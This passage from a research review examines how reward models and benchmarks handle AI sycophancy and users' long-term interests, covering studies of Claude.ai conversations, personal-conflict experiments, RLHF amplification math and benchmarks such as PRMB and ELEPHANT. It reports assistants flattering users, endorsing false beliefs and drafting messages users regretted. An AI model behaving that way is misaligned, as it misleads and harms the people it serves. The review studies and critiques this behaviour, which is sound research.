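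Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Reality distortion potential arose far more often from the assistant endorsing what the user already believed than from it inventing falsehoods, which it seldom did.

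Sharma and colleagues also searched for what they call actualised disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant had written. They found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%, but no signs of actualised value judgement distortion. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages, often to partners, former partners or relatives, that the assistant had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

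These figures are the closest the study comes to observed harm, and they could be too low or too high. Someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to go back and tell the assistant, so the method probably misses many cases. But 0.018% of 1.5 million is only about 270 conversations, and if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce 150 false cases. The researchers also had only the users' words as evidence that the events took place.

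### Thumbs up before the regret

Users can rate a Claude.ai conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 of these rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there were signs of actual disempowerment, thumbs-up ratings were well below average if the user had apparently acted or made a judgement against their own values, but still above average if the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since the classifier often relied on expressions of regret, and a regretful user is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Even so, the results suggest that asking people again later would expose only some bad answers. A user whose message ended a relationship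 may change their mind about the assistant, but one who still believes in an imaginary conspiracy has no reason to.

The comparison can't show that users liked the disempowering part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole exchange and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for help with a breakup message may rate the conversation highly just because the message is well written. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than code.

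### A preference model that barely discriminates

A more direct test is whether a preference model favours a disempowering answer over an alternative. Sharma and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could be disempowering. Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times, with instructions that encouraged such replies, and the researchers kept the 360 conversations that most reliably led to disempowering replies.

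Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 classified them. If a user asked for a moral verdict, for example, a direct verdict counted as disempowering. A reply could avoid this by declining, directing the user back to their own values, or asking whether they really wanted a verdict. The researchers applied best-of-N selection with a standard Anthropic preference model, about the size of Sonnet 4.5 and trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. For comparison, they used two artificial selectors, one that always avoided disempowering replies when it could and one that always chose them.

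Suppose 30% of the replies to a prompt are disempowering and N is 8. The selector that avoids disempowering replies would return one only if all eight were disempowering, which happens less than once in 10,000 (0.3⁸). The selector that picks a disempowering reply whenever there is one would return one 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). A preference model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would leave the rate at 30%.

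Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. It did not substantially raise the rate as N increased, although the thumbs data might suggest it would, and it did not substantially lower it either. The average could also hide opposite preferences on different prompts. The Opus classifications were noisy and sometimes differed between two replies that gave the same advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. Some direct verdicts may also have been what the user needed, in which case a good preference model should sometimes choose them.

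### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test whether sycophantic answers change what people think and intend. They first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

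In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from that forum and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum's criticism. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. They then rated how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

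| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (+62%) | −1.34 (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (+43%) | −1.04 (−21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The reply's style and its supposed source made no significant difference to either outcome. Participants still trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the experiments and reports that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these results are not pairwise preferences, but they suggest that people comparing the two would tend to choose the sycophantic one.

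Unlike the Claude.ai data, the experiments establish a cause. But they measure what people said immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised or their relationships suffered. "Dependence" in the title likewise refers to trust and a stated wish to return. The live chats compared a sycophantic assistant with a non-sycophantic one, and nobody outside the conflict had judged who was right. Part of the difference could therefore come from the non-sycophantic assistant persuading people to apologise for things that were not their fault. This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, where there was a clear consensus that the user was wrong.

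### How training can enlarge a small preference

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically how a preference for agreement passes from labels to an assistant. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it.

As in the first section, RLHF maximises average reward minus λ times the KL distance from the starting policy. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the share afterwards is

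p′ = p m₁ / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀].

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. Sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Suppose a policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.5 and every correction 1.0. With λ at 0.5, training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54%. Halving λ, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, raises it to 76%. If corrections had the half-point advantage instead, the share would fall to 14% with λ at 0.5. With the original scores and λ at 0.5, a policy that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time after training.

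A reward model with high ranking accuracy can still lead training to favor agreeing answers over corrections. If every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth score 4, the reward model ranks the correction higher in 90% of pairs. With λ at 4, training lowers the share of agreeing answers slightly, from 30% to 28%. With λ at 1, it raises the share to 50%, because the few very high scores dominate m₁. Best-of-N can reverse direction in the same way. With these scores, choosing from 4 answers cuts the share to about 12%, but choosing from 16 raises it to about 39%. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical example of such a reversal and find that the reward distributions of real models can be skewed differently for the two kinds of answer.

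The relevant labels compare an agreeing answer with a correction. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score when their average log-odds of winning, log[q/(1 − q)] for a win probability q, is above zero. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine comparisons out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, and corrections will score slightly higher on average.

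To find out how often reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues added wrong suggestions or unfounded doubts from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, the answers chosen by best-of-N became more sycophantic as N increased, while on the others they became less sycophantic. A policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

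These results support the mechanism, although the test answers came from a model instructed to agree with or correct the user, and spontaneous answers may differ. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is λ log(m₁/m₀) for each agreeing answer when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example with scores of 1.5 and 1.0, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the unwanted advantage. They did not train a model with this penalty. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and a policy in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

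### Agreement in three sets of human labels

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preference labels. They separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. The researchers, all at Meta when they did the work, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The model matched human judgements on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

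In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. The Chatbot Arena labels, like those in PPE, are votes by the site's users. In Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose the answers they preferred. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

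| Data set | Comparisons | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

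The more agreeable of two answers wins about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the idea that human feedback simply teaches flattery, partly because the gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate.

That fits HH-RLHF, but Chatbot Arena looks worse. Of the combinations of validity and subject reported for the Arena, invalid moral claims (+23.4) and contested moral claims (+19.6) have the largest gaps. The Arena's gap also grows from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while the gap in HH-RLHF falls from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena voters therefore seem to favor agreement most in some of the cases where it could do the most harm.

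The +23.4 figure may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The figure also depends on a language model's judgment of which moral claims were invalid. The gaps don't separate agreeableness from other qualities. In Chatbot Arena, different models usually wrote the two answers, so the more agreeable one might have won because it was better written.

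### Sycophancy from other sources

Even if the labels clearly favored agreement, that would not prove that they made assistants sycophantic. To find where sycophancy originated, Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of three open models from successive stages of training. Developers usually pre-train a model on large amounts of text, then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on preferences. The preference stage for these three models used DPO or a related method.

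The researchers tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure and whether they echoed users' opinions. They used a test called ELEPHANT to measure social sycophancy in the models' advice. The table gives the sycophancy scores before and after preference training.

| Model | Abandoning correct answers | Echoing opinions | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
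| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was only about +0.3 points. OLMo's largest increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used automatically checked rewards instead of preferences.

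Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. On average, the fine-tuning data triggered it about as strongly as the preference data in SmolLM3, more strongly in Tülu 3 and less strongly in OLMo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. Within the preference data, the chosen answers triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three models, so the labels favoured sycophancy to some extent.

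The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is stronger than this evidence supports. The three models are small, and much of their fine-tuning data was written by stronger models that had already had preference training, so sycophancy could have come from the preference labels used to train those stronger models. In Tülu 3's own preference data, GPT-4o chose the better answers. The study is good evidence that preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy, but it is little evidence of what would happen if developers trained on users' votes.

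Labels from a language model depend on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. Claude's instructions did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B separately with each rubric.

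After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap of 2.95 points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.89%, so emphasising the values added only about two points. Because the researchers chose the values to produce this effect, the gap isn't an estimate for a typical rubric. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went both ways.

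Sycophancy can also increase after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 assistants they tested, by 7 points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The profile, which should help an assistant tailor its advice, also made it more likely to endorse the user's mistakes. A benchmark that gives a reward model only the prompt and the answers can't detect this effect.

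### What follows for benchmarks based on votes

Some of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what the researchers compared. The thumbs ratings come from different conversations, while a preference model compares answers to the same message. Anthropic also trained its preference model to favour honest and harmless answers, so its scores should differ from raw user approval. Shapira and colleagues' mechanism is compatible with the small average change that Yang and colleagues found, since a reward that favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest could raise or lower the average. The findings still conflict on the preference stage, which increased sycophancy in Shapira and colleagues' PPO comparison but in fewer than half of Yang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which result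 is more typical.

A small average preference can still matter if training optimises for it strongly enough. Under Bradley-Terry, a 59% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. If answers that agree with the user had that advantage over answers that correct them, a policy that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree about 47% of the time afterwards with λ at 0.5, and about 94% with λ at 0.1. These figures illustrate only how much the result depends on the strength of the optimisation, because real training rarely reaches the ideal solution and responds to many other features of an answer.

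The Chatbot Arena results are the most relevant to PPE's human-vote benchmark. If the two answers are equally agreeable in 50 of 100 comparisons about invalid moral claims, which is about the usual rate for the Arena, a gap of 23.4 means that voters chose the more agreeable answer in about 37 of the other 50 and the less agreeable one in about 13. A sycophantic reward model that always favoured the more agreeable answer would match 73% of those 50 votes, so it would score much higher on the benchmark than one that always favoured the less agreeable answer, which would match 27%.

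But if such comparisons made up 1% of the benchmark, switching between the two reward models would change total accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. A developer therefore can't tell from the total whether a reward model has learned to favour inappropriate agreement. Reporting accuracy separately for valid and invalid claims, and for high and low stakes, would reveal this without collecting new votes.

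New labels from people who did not write the prompts might also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, as in Chatbot Arena, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer the answer that shares it. Community Alignment's small gap shows that preference for agreement isn't inevitable, but its annotators, instructions and prompts all differ from the Arena's, so the reason for the smaller gap is unknown.

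Correcting votes for sycophancy would still miss some of the harm Sharma and colleagues observed. The people who regretted their messages had asked for help with what to say, and often there was no false claim for the assistant to challenge. A labeller shown two drafts could pick the better-written one without considering whether the user should have written the message alone, and a reward model could learn the same preference.

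## Which benchmarks come closest to testing long-term user interests?

PRMB is the reward-model benchmark that comes closest to testing long-term user interests. It compares replies in counselling, and its labels reflect what counsellors say to clients and what clients have described as harmful. But neither its labels nor those of newer benchmarks on role play, empathy and personal preferences take into account what happens to people afterwards.

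These benchmarks can be compared by what would have to happen to a user for a label to be wrong. In PPE, a label from a vote records only which answer the voter preferred, so it is wrong only if the voter misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. It would still be right if the voter followed the winning advice and lost money.

### Four kinds of label

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional assistant mode optimised for long-term well-being. One of their examples is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. A reply such as "They're probably just busy" is comforting and not necessarily wrong, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest assessment of the relationship.

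A benchmark could pair this reply with one that asks what the user has noticed so far. The label could then be any of the following:

- an immediate preference, if a user or another rater reads both replies and picks one
- a forecast of benefit, if a counsellor or other expert judges which reply will help more
- a conduct rule, if the better reply is the one that follows a principle, such as not reassuring people without evidence
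- an observed outcome, if researchers give each reply to some users and find out weeks later how they are doing.

Only the observed outcome depends on what happens to users, but the other labels can still be informative. An expert who has seen many similar cases may forecast well, and a conduct rule may rest on good research. For example, Anderson and colleagues suggest scoring whether a reply helps the user live with ambiguity, because psychologists link this to well-being. They add that researchers would still have to validate such markers against outcomes that matter.

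The checkable labels in the general benchmarks are conduct rules in this sense. They require an answer to be correct, follow the prompt or decline a dangerous request.

### Counselling over six sessions

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhou team that built RMB) draws on 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches clients to notice and question thoughts that make them feel worse. Each case has six sessions. The cases come from textbooks, the American Psychological Association's website and DiaCBT, a synthetic data set. Each of the 13,893 prompts gives the reward model a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far and the latest exchanges. About half of the prompts come with two possible replies and the rest with five.

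The better reply is always the original one from the case. Ten language models wrote the worse replies, following instructions to include a flaw only an expert would notice. The flaws come from a review of studies in which clients described bad experiences of therapy. The review sorts these experiences into 21 types, including a therapist who doesn't listen, a therapist who judges the client, loss of hope, and increased problems after therapy.

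To check the labels, three licensed CBT practitioners each chose between the replies in 200 pairs. They picked the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and their majority vote agreed with 96% of the labels. All three made the same choice in 84% of pairs. Together, these percentages imply that all three preferred the supposedly worse reply in about eight of the 200 pairs. That is a low error rate, and the 96% agreement is far higher than the roughly 75% between RMB's labels and its annotators.

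PRMB's labels are forecasts of benefit. A label would stay the same even if the client had dropped out after hearing the original reply, or would have recovered faster after hearing the flawed one. It would be wrong only if practitioners would choose differently. Clients' reports of harm influenced the choice of flaws, which ties PRMB more closely to real consequences than the other benchmarks. However, no client ever received the flawed replies. For the type "increased problems after therapy", a language model wrote replies to suggest that effect. In the cases from DiaCBT, the counsellor is simulated too.

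### PRMB scores and the downstream test

The table shows six of the 16 models that Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested. Random guessing would succeed on 50% of the pairs and 20% of the lists of five.

| Model | Pairs | Lists of five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (judge) | 78.0 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 83.7 | 62.7 | 73.2 |
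| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7 | 60.9 | 72.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 81.2 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 45.6 | 59.3 |

The model in the last row ranked first in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results but ranks 14th of 16 here. A developer who used the general leaderboard to choose a model for a counselling assistant would have picked one of the weakest.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues take the lower scores on lists as a sign that pairs overestimate a reward model's reliability. As with RewardBench 2, much of the drop probably comes from the format. If the top model's mistakes were independent, its score would fall from 86.5% on pairs to about 56% on lists, but it fell only to 67%.

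Six leading reward models averaged 85.8% pair accuracy at detecting a therapist's misbehaviour, such as judging the client, and 79.4% at detecting signs of harmful treatment, such as loss of hope or increased problems. Signs of harmful treatment matter more for long-term interests, but they may be harder to detect partly because a single reply can hardly show that a client's problems will increase. Judges did somewhat better when their prompts included retrieved material about CBT. All three judges tested did worse on the lists when told to reason step by step.

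For the downstream test, four small language models each wrote 16 replies to new counselling prompts, and each reward model picked one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues scored the chosen replies with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity, by comparing them with a counsellor's reply. Reward models' results on PRMB had a rank correlation of 0.70 with these scores (p ≈ 0.036), compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067). The p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models, which is too few to show that PRMB is the better predictor.

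The test is also close to circular, because PRMB gives reward models credit for preferring the original counsellor replies, and BERTScore measures how closely a reply resembles those same replies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A reply that would have helped a client more than the counsellor's own could score lower because it was different.

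### Answers that fit one user's wishes

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a data set that links each question to the user's earlier questions and to a rubric of about five points the user wanted an answer to address. They cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers, one following the user's rubric and one deliberately avoiding it.

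Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. Across the three topics, the better answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the user's rubric, and the worse ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The worse answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user. A reward model that doesn't account for personal preferences can therefore still get some pairs right.

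No model scored above 76% in any of the three topics.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

Despite the benchmark's name, these scores are a limited measure of personalisation, because the reward models normally got no information about the user. Ma and colleagues withheld it because standard reward models aren't trained to use user profiles, and adding the raw profile made the scores worse. Without a profile, a reward model must give an answer the same score whoever asked the question, so it can only guess what a typical person would want. When Gemini had the rubric and the user's profile, it chose correctly in 98% to 99% of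 pairs.

Part of the remaining signal is stylistic. A simple classifier that counted only common function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the better arts answer 65.0% of the time after training on similar pairs. Nine of the 17 off-the-shelf models scored lower on arts. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so they don't seem to depend on exact wording.

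In one item, a user has a problem involving a supervisor, and the rubric includes "communication with supervisor". The answer labeled better encourages a structured conversation, while the other is narrowly technical. The label would be wrong only if the rubric misstated what the user wanted, so it would still be correct if the conversation went badly and the user lost their job. The labels are therefore immediate preferences, although the user expressed them before seeing an answer and without comparing two answers.

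### Six reward models and a weak correlation

Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of downstream performance. They used six reward models for both best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model then judged the policy's answers against the same user rubrics.

The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues stress that the correlations for two older personalised test sets are lower, at 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are too few to show a real difference. They also defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy figure comes from around 1,000 pairs. That makes the individual scores fairly precise, but the correlation is still based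 on only six reward models.

The individual results are even less reassuring. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the six but gave the second-best results with both methods. After PPO, its policy scored 0.329, almost the same as the 0.333 from InternLM2-7B-Reward, which had the highest accuracy. InternLM2-20B-Reward was about 11 points more accurate than InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, but its policy scored 0.077, below the untrained policy's 0.136. PPO ran without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which may have made bad results more likely.

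Even a strong correlation would have shown only that reward models that favour a user's stated wishes help a policy meet those wishes. This would be useful for personalisation, but it wouldn't show that users benefit later.

### What a reward model encodes and what it rewards

MRMBench, introduced in *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a reward model's internal state contains information about six qualities of an answer: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels are people's ratings of single answers, taken from two existing data sets, PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the other five qualities.

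Let h be a scalar reward model's internal state at the end of an answer, and w the weights of its output layer. Huo and colleagues leave h unchanged and train a separate classifier, called a probe, with its own weights W:

score = h · w
predicted label = the most likely label under softmax(hW).

For each quality, the classifier trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers and then labels about 1,000 new ones. The easy version has two possible labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

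GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, compared with 75.2% and 62.0% for a baseline built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Five of the 16 models in the main table have the same accuracy on complexity in the easy version, 90.9%. This could happen if their classifiers gave nearly every answer the more common label, in which case the score would reveal little about the reward model.

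A more basic limitation is that the MRMBench result depends on a reward model's internal states (h) but not on its output weights (w). Two reward models with identical internal states and opposite output weights would get the same MRMBench score, even though they would rank answers in opposite orders. The benchmark can therefore show that a reward model distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, but not that it scores the harmless ones higher.

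Huo and colleagues report correlations above 0.8, for each of the six qualities, between a reward model's accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench and how often the policy trained with it using PPO beat the starting policy. The ten reward models came from two base models, each trained on five amounts of data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data probably improved both the reward models' internal states and the final policies, which would produce a high correlation even if MRMBench couldn't distinguish between reward models with equal amounts of training. Malik and colleagues' 17 reward models varied in more ways, and among them, once benchmark scores reached a middling level, higher scores brought no clear gain in PPO.

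The probe method may be more useful as a warning during training. Huo and colleagues had PPO skip any answer whose internal state was unlike those associated with the six qualities. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% for PPO that skipped the same number of answers at random.

None of the six qualities concerns the user's later situation. Five of the six sets of labels record raters' immediate judgements, and the sixth, for harmlessness, applies a conduct rule. For example, a verbose answer would be correctly labelled verbose even if it saved the user from a serious mistake six months later.

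### Role play and emotional support

Some labels in RoleRMBench could even work against a user's long-term interests. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares replies from assistants playing a character, such as Harry Potter. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language technology judged the replies on seven capabilities, including staying in character, safety and "attractiveness", defined as engaging the user through expressive language.

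InternLM2-20B-Reward, the best existing scalar model, averaged 70.6%. Ding and colleagues' own RoleRM reached 88.3% after training on rankings from annotators who applied much the same criteria. This shows that a reward model can learn these preferences. The published percentages imply that only about 68 pairs test attractiveness, so small differences in scores on that category mean little.

RoleRMBench's labels record immediate preferences. If a user stayed up until three every morning talking to a character, this would seem to confirm that the engaging reply was labelled correctly. People have good reasons to enjoy fiction, so engagement isn't bad in itself. But a developer who uses RoleRMBench to choose a reward model for a companion app should know that it has no label for excessive use.

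*HEART* (2026) contains 300 emotional-support dialogues in which someone, such as an overwhelmed student or an exhausted parent, seeks help. Both people and language models wrote replies, and judges who didn't know who had written them chose the more supportive of each pair and gave reasons. Practising clinicians helped with the rubric, whose five criteria include whether the reply picks up on the details of the person's situation. The pairs can be used as they are to test reward models, but their labels reflect how supportive a reply feels to someone other than the person who needed support.

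*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model, not a benchmark. It scores empathy from the perspectives of both the supporter and the person seeking help. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report improvements of over 10% on an emotional-intelligence benchmark and a set of everyday conversations. Including the recipient's perspective is a reasonable step, but they evaluate how the recipient receives the reply emotionally, not how that person is doing later.

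*MICA* (2026) describes three tests of emotional intelligence that apply to assistants. EmoBench has 400 multiple-choice questions, whose right and wrong options could serve directly as labelled pairs. In EQ-Bench, a language model grades role plays and analyses. EMPA comes closest to following a user over time. An assistant has up to 45 turns to calm a simulated user, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also the judge. The assistant fails if the user's emotional state gets worse for five turns in a row. The result resembles an observed outcome, but because the user is a language model, it is a forecast of how a person would react, and it doesn't cover what happens after the conversation. To make pairs from EMPA, a developer could restart a conversation from the same point with two different replies and label the reply that leaves the simulated user calmer as the better one.

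### Pairs for sycophancy

An experiment by Shapira and colleagues is the closest thing to a sycophancy benchmark for reward models. It used public reward models to score answers that agreed with a user's belief and answers that corrected it. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher was similar across several source data sets and reward-model designs. The experiment compares average scores, but each agreeing answer could also be paired with a correction, with the correction labelled as better under the rule that an assistant should not endorse a false belief. That label would be wrong if the user's belief turned out to be true.

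Other researchers have made pairs like these to test assistants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Beacon, in which a model must choose between two answers to a single message, as a test of the tension between accuracy and submissiveness. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses four data sets that offer a sycophantic and a neutral reply to each prompt. A reward model could score both replies without new labels. The paper also uses Syco-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a model sides with the user against a friend. That test could be adapted into two prompts about the same quarrel, one from each person's point of view.

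Always favouring the less agreeable reply would be a poor rule, though, because agreement is often appropriate, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' labels showed. A useful benchmark therefore needs some prompts on which the user is right.

### ELEPHANT and two sides of a quarrel

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures social sycophancy, in which an assistant protects the user's self-image too much. It takes the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" to mean the image people want to maintain in front of others. It covers emotional validation, indirect advice, acceptance of the user's framing, and moral sycophancy. Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare stages of training.

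For the first three behaviours, an LLM judge records whether each reply shows the behaviour, and also scores replies written by people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses posts from the Reddit forum where readers decide who is in the wrong, and gives each reply a one or a zero for each behaviour. The test for moral sycophancy gives a model the same conflict once from each person's perspective and counts the model as sycophantic if it finds neither person in the wrong.

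*ELEPHANT* reports that 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, and that they took whichever side the user was on in 48% of the moral conflicts. Wang (2026) audited and extended the moral measure in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found less of this behaviour in a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, but one model is little basis for a general conclusion.

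The two-sided conflicts are particularly suitable for conversion. For example, two flatmates quarrel over unpaid rent, and the forum blames the first. When the first flatmate asks for advice, a reply that points out the mistake should score higher than one that excuses it. When the second asks, the reply that confirms they did nothing wrong should score higher. A reward model would earn the point only if it got both right. One that always flatters would fail on the first flatmate, one that always criticises would fail on the second, and one that chooses at random would earn the point 25% of the time.

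The label depends on the forum's judgment of the quarrel, which could be wrong, perhaps because the post left something out. The label wouldn't change even if the apology ended the friendship. ELEPHANT takes a step towards a reward-model benchmark by applying its measures to existing preference data, and it finds that the labels reward social sycophancy. This tests the people or models who supplied the labels, not a reward model.

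### Autonomy, humane technology and flourishing

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) comes closest to testing for independent judgement. It covers six behaviours that affect people's control over their choices, including avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Language models simulate the users' requests and grade the assistants' answers. The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, an important weakness that can't be seen from the overall score.

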